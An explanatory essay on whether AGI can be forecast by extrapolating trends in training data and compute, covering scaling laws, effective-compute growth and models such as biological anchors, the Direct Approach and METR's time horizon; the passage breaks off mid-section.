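# Can AGI be forecast by extrapolating data and compute, or does it need a new research path?

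## What the question asks, and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. Several large companies are trying to build one. Nobody has a theory of how much further they have to go, so people trying to predict when AGI will arrive extrapolate from things they can measure, usually the amount of data and the amount of calculation, or compute, that developers use to train their systems.

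Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known forecasts of this kind in June 2024. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he observed that the compute behind leading models had grown about threefold a year, and that better algorithms had added a similar gain each year. Over four years, this growth had taken OpenAI's models from GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high-school student. He thought another jump of that size by 2027 could well produce models that do the work of an AI researcher, and wrote that accepting this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

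Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, doesn't think the trend in data and compute leads to AGI. He considers large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* after he spoke in India in February 2026. He left Meta to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves, and his company, AMI, reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

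### How a language model is made and run

An LLM is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Nearly all LLMs use an architecture called the transformer, which processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. As it processes each token, a transformer weighs how relevant each earlier token is and draws on them accordingly.

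Pretraining comes first. The developer feeds text to the network, and at every position the network assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training program then checks how much probability the network gave to the token that really did come next. The average error is the loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the network gave the correct token tᵢ after seeing the tokens before it. The loss is 0.69 if the network always gives the correct token a probability of one half, and 2.30 if it always gives one tenth. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network acquires whatever helps it predict text, including grammar, geography and arithmetic that nobody explicitly taught it.

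A pretrained model continues text, so developers train it further to answer questions and complete tasks. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and coding, a program can score attempts automatically, for example by checking whether code passes its tests.

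Once training ends, the parameters normally stay fixed. The model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token takes a roughly similar amount of calculation. Generating 10,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer therefore takes about a hundred times as much calculation as generating 100. The calculation used to produce answers is called inference-time compute, and developers can use more of it to get better answers without training a bigger model.

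The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter per token. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. That agrees with the estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* reproduces this estimate, along with about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. Forecasters also use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a better algorithm reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP using that algorithm counts as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

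"Data" is a less precise term. In pretraining it has mostly meant text that people wrote, and the supply of that looks tight. Aschenbrenner noted that Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a large public scrape of the internet contains about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. In RL the data are tasks and the model's own attempts at them, so the constraint is how many tasks somebody can score. In the speech that the Hindustan Times covered, LeCun said that the public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in four years. By that count, developers have used up the text but barely touched the much larger supply of other data, such as video. Anyone who forecasts that training data will keep growing has to specify which kind they mean.

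### Which AGI?

Forecasters attach their dates to different things. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review whose text LLMs mostly drafted under the researchers' direction, list eight definitions. Three of those, and a stricter version of a fourth, cover most of the ground:

- Systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. OpenAI uses this definition in its charter. It leaves open which work counts and how much of it is "most".
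- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is the wording in the largest surveys of AI researchers.
- Systems that match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Some recent forecasting models aim at this target.
- Systems with the cognitive range of a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues turned this into a score across ten abilities taken from human intelligence testing, and in 2025 gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%.

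These definitions can't be placed on a single scale of difficulty. A system could outdo the best experts at all desk work and still fall short of HLMI because it cannot wire a house. LeCun's remark that no robot can yet do what a cat can do is a much stronger objection under a definition that includes physical tasks than under one that covers only cognitive work. (He dislikes the term AGI because he considers human intelligence specialised.) The same label can also refer to different standards. An older survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, used "high-level machine intelligence" for machines that do most professions as well as a typical human, and Sarma and colleagues pair that looser definition with dates researchers had given for the stricter one.

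The choice of term can shift a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence. It reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. Some were asked when HLMI would be feasible, and others when "full automation of labour" would be, meaning that for any occupation, somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the survey team fitted a curve to each set and averaged the curves. The averaged forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116.

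The two events sound nearly identical, but the forecasts for them are 69 years apart. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task ought to beat them at every occupation. Grace and colleagues did not know what caused the gap, but they offered some possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The labour question followed others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made people more cautious. Some may also have taken "occupation" to include physical work, or have answered when firms would adopt the machines, although the question asked about feasibility.

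The question format also affected the forecasts. Respondents who named the year in which HLMI would reach a fixed probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

None of this involves a different assumption about chips or training data. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports that the gap remained when the same group repeated the survey in December 2024, with dates of 2042 and 2098. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers using a lower bar, which requires only that AGI do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them said AGI already exists. The poll is small and drew on different people, so it cannot isolate the effect of the definition. Still, an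 AGI forecast is nearly useless without its definition.

### Continuation and sufficiency

A forecaster needs two claims to derive a date for AGI from current trends, and the word "extrapolation" covers both without distinguishing them. Continuation is the claim that the trends in inputs and performance will go on. Sufficiency is the claim that following those trends far enough leads to AGI.

A hypothetical example shows how they interact. Suppose that today's methods would produce AGI with a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP. GPT-4, released in 2023, used at most about 4 × 10²⁵, so the AGI run would need at least about 25,000 times more compute, or 4.4 orders of magnitude. If compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, that run happens around 2032. If growth is half as fast, it happens around 2041. If money or electricity runs out at 10²⁸ FLOP, it never happens, even though the method would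 have worked. And if no amount of compute would produce AGI with this method, the extrapolation still gives a date for the 10³⁰ FLOP run, but that run produces only a very large language model.

LeCun expects considerable further progress from LLMs but denies that it will be enough. The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that he told *Wired* LLMs are getting really good at generating code and will probably become useful in many more applications, but that this will not lead to human-level intelligence "at all". More progress of this kind should not change his mind, because he already expects it.

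The reverse position gets less attention but is coherent. Someone might think that a big enough transformer trained on enough text would reach AGI, but that the world does not contain enough text. Aschenbrenner came close to this view in discussing what he called the data wall. He conceded that without new methods, pretraining would run out of scraped text and progress would level off despite the investment. He expected the laboratories to find a way around this through synthetic data, RL or methods that learn more from less data. His extrapolation therefore assumes inventions that nobody had published when he made it.

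The two claims also need different evidence. Better benchmark scores support continuation, but Sarma and colleagues point out that people on both sides expect scores to keep improving. Evidence for or against sufficiency would come from testing bigger models on tasks unlike anything in their training.

### What a new path would replace

People who deny that more data and compute are sufficient for AGI usually say it needs a new paradigm. A paradigm here means a research programme's basic combination of architecture, training objective and data source. For the LLMs of 2020, these were the transformer, next-token prediction and human-written text. Critics may want to change one or more of these.

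The mildest change adds a stage of training, as RL on automatically checked tasks did. It kept the transformer and pretraining but added a new objective (the reward) and a new source of data (the model's own attempts). Aschenbrenner had foreseen changes of roughly this sort, which he called "unhobbling" and classed as "paradigm-expanding", and he counted them in his forecast as one more source of progress. People who said in 2023 that bigger pretraining runs would not be enough and people who said the trend would hold can therefore both claim to have been right.

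Replacing the transformer is a larger change, but its effect on the forecast depends on what the new network does. If it reaches the same loss with less compute, forecasters can count it as a gain in algorithmic efficiency and keep extrapolating the same trend. Aschenbrenner allowed for breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer at the optimistic end of his range. If the new network instead learns things that no transformer learns at any affordable size, forecasters can't use curves fitted to transformers to predict when it will arrive or how fast it will improve.

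Replacing deep learning itself, the training of many-layered neural networks by small adjustments to their parameters, would almost completely cut the connection between trends in FLOP and the date of AGI. The successor might search for programs, reason with explicit symbols, or work in some way nobody has thought of yet. Its date would depend on when somebody has the idea, and trends in FLOP would matter only if the new method also needs a lot of computation. Sarma and colleagues associate targeted changes in architecture with AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and a break from deep learning with AGI in the 2050s or later. These ranges summarise what each camp tends to believe and are not based on calculations.

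LeCun's proposal is less drastic than the phrase "dead end" suggests. His Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture learns from video and other sensory data, and predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of the next token or pixel. This changes the objective and the source of data, but it is still deep learning and can run on transformers. He would also keep LLMs. In an interview that the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網 summarised in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, he said they would handle language, code and mathematics, alongside a separate component that predicts the consequences of actions.

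### How the question arose

The first extrapolations of this kind used only hardware trends. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the human brain performs the equivalent of about ten trillion operations a second. He extrapolated the growth of computing power to predict that supercomputers would match it by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made similar projections from 1999 on and settled on 2029 for human-level AI. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure in the early 2000s, earlier than he had predicted. Computing power had kept growing, but hardware alone did not produce human-level AI, because nobody knew what program to run.

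LLMs seemed to supply the missing program. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and compute grow, and GPT-3 followed within months. Forecasters could now extend a relation between compute and measured performance, where Moravec had only a comparison with the brain. By 2022 researchers who doubted that scale alone would be enough, including LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, were publishing objections, mostly to sufficiency. From 2024 doubts about continuation also became more prominent, and some came from people who had built the models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because computers keep improving but there is only one internet. By then OpenAI had released o1, a model trained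 with RL to reason at length before answering, and other developers soon did the same. People still disagree about whether this extended the earlier approach or started a new one.

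## The case for extrapolating data and compute

Most arguments for dating AGI from the trends follow the same steps, though their advocates seldom number them:

1. The inputs have grown steadily. For more than a decade, developers have multiplied the compute behind their largest models several times over each year, while also using more data and finding more efficient algorithms.
2. Performance has improved predictably as the inputs grew.
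3. The improvement has been general. One training run makes a model better at law, chemistry and programming, without anybody working on those subjects one by one.
4. Nobody has identified a point short of human ability where the improvement must stop.
5. The default forecast is therefore more of the same, up to AGI.

The case for extrapolation is inductive, so it needs no theory of what intelligence is, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to explain where the trend will break and why. Growth in data and compute supports the claim that the trend will continue, but the claim that this is enough to reach AGI has to rest on claims about performance. Sarma and colleagues distrust precise dates for AGI but still think that some inputs to such forecasts have predictive value. Compute follows the economics of hardware, investors are risking their own money, and scaling laws have shown empirical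 regularity.

### The scaling laws

The evidence that performance improves predictably starts with OpenAI's work of 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When a model had plenty of data and training, its loss depended on its number of parameters, N, in a simple way:

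L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters, N, multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Data and compute followed formulas of the same kind, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050. These formulas are power laws, which appear as straight lines on a graph with logarithmic axes, and the lines showed no visible bend over more than six orders of magnitude. The shape of the network mattered very little. Deep, narrow networks reached nearly the same loss as shallow, wide ones with the same number of parameters. Forecasting from these quantities therefore looks possible, because the forecaster doesn't need to know the details of the design.

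Kaplan and colleagues turned out to be wrong about how to divide compute between model size and data. Given ten times more compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times bigger, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each in this case. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments made to a model shrink during training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be.

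DeepMind then tested this conclusion by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on almost every evaluation.

Their formula for the loss has three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Both shrink as the model and its data grow, but E remains. E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the training runs.

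Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication attempt by Epoch AI, found that the published constants fit the data poorly. They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in a chart and fitted the formula again. The original team confirmed the cause: its fitting program had stopped too early. With the new constants, the predicted loss for Chinchilla is

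L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.974

The table repeats the calculation for Gopher and for a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and tokens, which would take a hundred times the compute.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
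| B and β | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Predicted loss, Gopher | 1.967 | 2.000 |
| Predicted loss, Chinchilla | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Predicted loss, hypothetical model | 1.806 | 1.886 |

Both fits rank the three models in the same order and correctly predict that Chinchilla outperforms the much larger Gopher. But the original constants predict a loss of 1.806 for the hypothetical model, below the limit of 1.817 that no model can reach under the newer constants. Fits to largely the same experiments can therefore differ on what loss is achievable with only two more orders of magnitude of compute.

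A stricter test is to hide the larger runs and predict their losses from the smaller ones. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to the lower-compute runs in the original data, and its predictions got worse across a fiftyfold gap in compute. Their own formula, which also accounts for how many examples the model sees between adjustments, predicted losses well at up to a thousand times the compute used for fitting. This supports the view that loss is predictable, but their largest runs used about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/100,000 of the compute estimated for GPT-4.

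The formula also shows why the forecast should include data as well as compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best ratio of tokens to parameters, which changes with compute only if α and β differ. They are nearly equal, so the ratio stays at about 20 tokens per parameter, and a hundred times more compute requires about ten times more text. Under the 2020 recipe from Kaplan and colleagues, it would have required only about 3.5 times more.

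### From lower loss to general ability

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but people want AGI for other tasks. With the newer constants, using a hundred times Chinchilla's compute would raise the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct next token from 13.9% to 15.2%, and no amount of compute would raise it above 16.2%. If this were the only gain from more compute, the case for extrapolation would be weak.

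Kaplan and colleagues anticipated this, suggesting that the distance from the floor could matter more than the loss itself, and that even a small decrease in it might represent a significant gain in quality. In the example above, the distance falls by more than half. They compared the smooth curve to economic growth, which reveals nothing about the particular inventions behind it. But they left open whether lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks.

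Chinchilla provided some of the best early evidence that a general change in training can improve performance on many specific tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that it did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. On 62 varied tasks from BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. Its developers had mostly changed the balance between parameters and text, without setting out to improve any of these subjects.

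Kaplan and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on a smaller scale. When they tested their models on kinds of text that differed from the training data, the loss was higher than on familiar text by a roughly constant amount, and the two losses fell together. Advocates of scaling take results like these as evidence that a model trained to predict text of all kinds has to learn something about every subject the text covers.

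I would not put too much weight on any one of these comparisons — it is worth being specific about why.

Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale. All of these tests consist of written questions that resemble text on the internet. They show broad ability on such questions, but AGI would have to do more than answer them.

### Why advocates expect no stopping point

Researchers have predicted limits to scaling before. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their formulas would contradict each other at around 10²⁴ FLOP, and conjectured that language models might reach their maximum performance there, though they warned that the figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 later used roughly 8 to 40 times that much compute. The contradiction arose because their recipe added so little data as compute grew, and Chinchilla's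 recipe removed that problem. Advocates of extrapolation can fairly say that the supposed limit applied only to one recipe, although the 2020 extrapolation did need correcting within two years.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner gives another example, a set of competition math problems called MATH. When researchers released it in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems, and the accompanying paper argued that bigger budgets and more parameters would not be a practical solution. The best score reached 50% by mid-2022 and over 90% by 2024. Aschenbrenner concluded that you should never bet against deep learning. But the example supports extrapolation less clearly than he suggests, because the paper had called for new algorithms and the field found some, including step-by-step reasoning.

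The broadest historical argument comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of RL. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge, and by a large margin. He gave four main examples:

- In chess, the program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game.
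- In Go, the same thing happened about 20 years later, with search combined with learning from self-play.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied on human knowledge even less.
- In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton describes a recurring pattern in AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into their systems, which helps at first and is personally satisfying. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from scaling up search or learning. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because these methods outperform the ones built on researchers' own insight.

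Supporters of scaling have reason to cite Sutton. LLMs learn grammar and facts from text without linguists writing them in, and many proposals to fix their weaknesses would add the kind of hand-built structure that lost in his examples. But his essay recommends the whole class of methods that keep improving with more computation and doesn't imply that any particular one will reach AGI, and he now criticises LLMs himself.

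More computation also needs a good method to use it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, points out that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess. Programs succeeded by searching more efficiently, for example by learning to estimate which positions are promising. On this reading, the bitter lesson is a reason to expect that methods that scale will win, but forecasters can't use it to predict when somebody will find the right one.

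### Ten times more effective compute a year

Effective compute puts chips, money and algorithms on one scale. Genewein and colleagues estimate three growth rates:

- Better hardware gives 1.5 times more compute per dollar each year, a trend they trace back six decades.
- Investment in hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the last decade.
- Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year.

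Hardware and investment together multiply compute by 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 a year, close to the observed growth of about four times a year for the largest training runs. Multiplying by three for algorithms gives 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10. Measured in orders of magnitude, more than two thirds of the growth in physical compute comes from spending, so the trend depends on how long investors can keep increasing their budgets. In Sutton's essay, the growth came instead from the falling cost of computation.

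Small changes in the yearly rates lead to enormous differences over a decade:

| Assumption | Growth per year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three rates as estimated | 11.25× | 180,000× | 32 billion× |
| Rounded down, as in the report | 10× | 100,000× | 10 billion× |
| Algorithms improve 6× a year | 22.5× | 5.8 million× | 33 trillion× |
| Investment stops growing | 4.5× | 1,800× | 3.4 million× |

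The sixfold rate for algorithms is a more recent estimate, which Genewein and colleagues also cite. Using it instead of the threefold rate makes the ten-year total about a thousand times larger. Errors in the other rates also compound. If all three true rates were 20% below the estimates, the ten-year total would be about 40 million, and if all three were 20% above, it would be nearly 8 trillion. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the range would still be wide.

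Researchers estimate the figure for algorithms by measuring how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older result, such as the image-recognition performance of a famous 2012 network. To extrapolate from this figure, forecasters must also assume that a method that reproduces an old result with a tenth of the compute would make a frontier model perform as if it had ten times more, which isn't necessarily true.

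Predicting how effective compute will translate into ability is harder than predicting effective compute itself, and Genewein and colleagues say that nobody can give a definitive answer. If each equal step in ability takes ten times more effective compute, tenfold growth a year produces steady progress. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, progress is exponential. The scaling laws don't settle which relationship holds. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, tenfold growth would remove about a third of the remaining reducible loss each year, but nobody knows how far that loss must fall before a model is an AGI.

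### Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Aschenbrenner dealt with this gap by comparing models with schoolchildren. He estimated that GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times more physical compute than GPT-2, and that better algorithms contributed another factor of 10 to 100. He reasoned that a similar increase should produce a similar jump in ability, and he expected effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4.

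At Aschenbrenner's trend rates, compute and algorithms each contribute half an order of magnitude a year, which gives a factor of 10,000 over four years rather than 100,000. To reach 100,000, he needs his best guess for algorithms, a factor of 100, and a factor of 1,000 from compute. He called that compute increase plausible, and thought a 100-fold compute increase very likely. His comparison of models with schoolchildren is a bigger weakness. GPT-4 could pass exams that most students fail while making mistakes that few students would make, so it is unclear what the next step on this scale would be. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the comparison was flawed, and attributed most of the unevenness in models' abilities to obvious limitations that developers could remove.

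Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now chief executive of Anthropic, argues more directly from the track record. He forecasts "powerful AI", a higher bar than most definitions of AGI, and imagines it as a country of 50 million people in a data centre, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that if the exponential continues, "it cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI beats humans at essentially everything. He added that the exponential was not certain to continue, but had a decade-long record.

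In the same essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. He noted that AI systems had become able to do tasks that take people several hours, citing an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. His argument therefore relies on more than the original scaling laws, because Kaplan and colleagues measured errors in predicting text, while Amodei is extrapolating a wide range of abilities. His "cannot possibly" follows only if the abilities in which AI still trails people are improving on the same exponential.

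Amodei was more confident in February. *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (Patel, 2026) reports that he expected a country of geniuses in a data centre within one to three years and considered it nearly certain by 2035. He traced this view to his 2017 hypothesis that progress depends mostly on a few factors, including raw compute, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps working at larger scales. He said that RL follows the same pattern as pretraining. Anthropic's business depends on that expectation, which is a reason to look for support outside the company but not to dismiss the argument.

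### What advocates count as part of the trend

Hardly any of these people think that developers can reach AGI just by training a bigger GPT-3 on more text. Aschenbrenner's forecast includes unhobbling, and Amodei's includes RL. Genewein and colleagues observe that the later stages of training, which often use synthetic tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more.

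Many advocates also expect AI to speed up its own development. Aschenbrenner thought that models capable of AI research would create intense feedback loops, and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that a generation of AI might autonomously build the next within one to two years. Genewein and colleagues identify this as the only factor that could make progress faster than exponential, since better AI would produce better research, which would produce better AI. They also note that physical and economic limits usually slow such growth long before it becomes runaway growth.

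Including algorithmic discoveries in the extrapolation makes the forecast more plausible but harder to test. If compute grows and progress stalls, the narrow version of the argument, based on data and compute alone, has failed, but someone who holds the broader version can reply that the next algorithm is late. Aschenbrenner answers that individual discoveries look random, but their combined effect has followed a straight line for years. That trend is a reasonable basis for expecting more discoveries of the usual kind, but a weaker basis for expecting them to include whatever AGI still requires.

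The DeepMind report supports forecasting from trends, but does not argue that data and compute alone will lead to AGI. Genewein and colleagues think the present pace might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, which would mean about a thousand times more effective compute than today, but that the current approach might also reach its natural limits by then. They describe a relatively broad consensus that existing methods are insufficient for human-level AGI, and list continual learning and more reliable decision-making among the missing capabilities. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes a similar position in a talk that a listener summarised in *Where do we go from here*. He expects the scaling laws to continue, but says it is not yet clear whether scale or new architectures will reach AGI, so his company is pursuing both.

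## How a compute trend is turned into a date for AGI

To get a date for AGI, a forecaster needs a growth rate for an input such as compute, a threshold that will count as AGI, and a rule that links the threshold to the input. The input is usually the easiest part to measure, and the threshold is the hardest because nobody has built an AGI and measured what it took. Forecasters have therefore based their thresholds on things such as the human brain, the statistics of text and the length of a working month.

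### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated the most influential early model as a draft report in 2020. She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI explains, her framework treats compute as a key bottleneck, so that a number of FLOP can stand in for the date. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and took several possible answers from biology:

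- **Lifetime.** If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, then growing up and learning for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, takes 10²⁴ FLOP.
- **Evolution.** All the nervous systems between the first neurons and modern humans performed very roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP.
- **Neural networks.** Suppose a network does about as much calculation per second as a brain, and developers train it the way they train other networks. The total then depends on how long the network must act before it learns whether it did well. Cotra used three ranges: seconds to minutes, hours to days, and weeks to years. A wait a thousand times longer makes training about a thousand times more expensive.
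- **Genome.** The network has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and needs long stretches of experience to set them.

Cotra gave the neural-network anchors 65% of the weight, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. The last 10% covered the possibility that all the anchors were too low. The result was a probability distribution over the compute required that spanned many orders of magnitude.

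To estimate what developers could afford, she then assumed a budget of $1 billion for the largest training run in 2025, doubling every two years up to 1% of US GDP. She expected compute per dollar to double every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the compute required every two to three years. For each year, she worked out how much of the distribution the largest affordable run would cover. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031. Her median was around 2050.

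The spread of the anchors is the main source of uncertainty in this forecast. Under Cotra's growth assumptions, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. It therefore takes two and a half years to grow by an order of magnitude, and changing the threshold by four orders of magnitude shifts the date by a decade. But her growth rates turned out to be low. At the tenfold yearly growth Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same change shifts the date by only four years.

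In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She had lowered the bar to AI that could automate AI research, and she thought training it might need only short waits for feedback. The unadjusted lifetime anchor, however, has proved too low. GPT-4 used at least 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and didn't transform the world, which supports Cotra's decision to give that anchor little weight.

Holden Karnofsky, who was one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, agreed with most of the specific criticisms of the model he had heard but still found it useful for setting bounds, as he explained in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* on his blog, Cold Takes. Bounds are easier to defend than the model's median estimate, because a comparison with evolution can suggest how much compute would be more than enough, but not how much less a good algorithm would need.

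### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, a forecasting model that bases its threshold on how much text a judge must read to tell a language model's writing from a person's. The more text the judge needs, the longer the tasks on which the language model can replace the person.

The scaling laws supply the link. A model's loss, L, exceeds the unavoidable loss, E, by an amount that measures how much each token helps an ideal judge to tell the two apart. To go from even odds to 90% confidence, the judge needs evidence worth ln 9, or about 2.2, in the same units. The number of tokens is therefore about

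k = 2.2 / (L − E)

With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later fitted, L − E for Chinchilla is 0.157, so the ideal judge needs only 14 tokens. A hundred times more compute lowers L − E to 0.069 and raises the number of tokens the judge needs to 32.

Suppose that the threshold is a research paper of 10,000 tokens. Human readers are much worse than an ideal judge, so the forecaster also has to guess how much more text they need. The same formula then gives the training compute, if parameters and data grow equally:

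| Text a human judge needs, compared with an ideal judge | Compute required |
|---|---|
| The same amount | 6 × 10³⁹ FLOP |
| 10 times more | 1.5 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| 100 times more | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The result depends mostly on the guess about human judges. Changing it from 10 to 100 lowers the compute requirement by more than five orders of magnitude, which is equivalent to almost six years of tenfold annual growth. No scaling experiment measures this value. The calculations also extrapolate the formula far beyond the training runs used to fit it.

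Barnett and Besiroglu treated their compute requirement as an upper bound, since a system might do a scientist's work without writing exactly like one. The bound holds only if a model that can imitate a scientist's writing can also do the scientist's work. A model could write a convincing paper about an experiment that nobody ran, so a judge who sees only the text may not be testing the ability to do research.

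### Adding automated research

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built a model in which AI speeds up its own development, a feedback that neither of these models includes. He drew on Cotra's anchors for the compute needed to automate all cognitive tasks, and added a lower threshold for AI that could automate 20% of them. Between the two thresholds, AI does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster and AI can automate more tasks sooner. Davidson's best guess was that going from 20% to 100% would take about three years.

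In a simplified case, the two thresholds are four orders of magnitude apart and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Getting from the first threshold to the second then takes four years, or three if automation doubles the pace halfway through. The time depends mostly on the gap between the thresholds, which nobody has measured. It also depends on how quickly research ideas become harder to find, because that could cancel the gain from having more researchers.

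### METR's time horizon

METR extrapolates performance directly, without estimating a compute requirement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Its 170 tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out a shell script from four file names, take about a second, and the longest take up to 30 hours.

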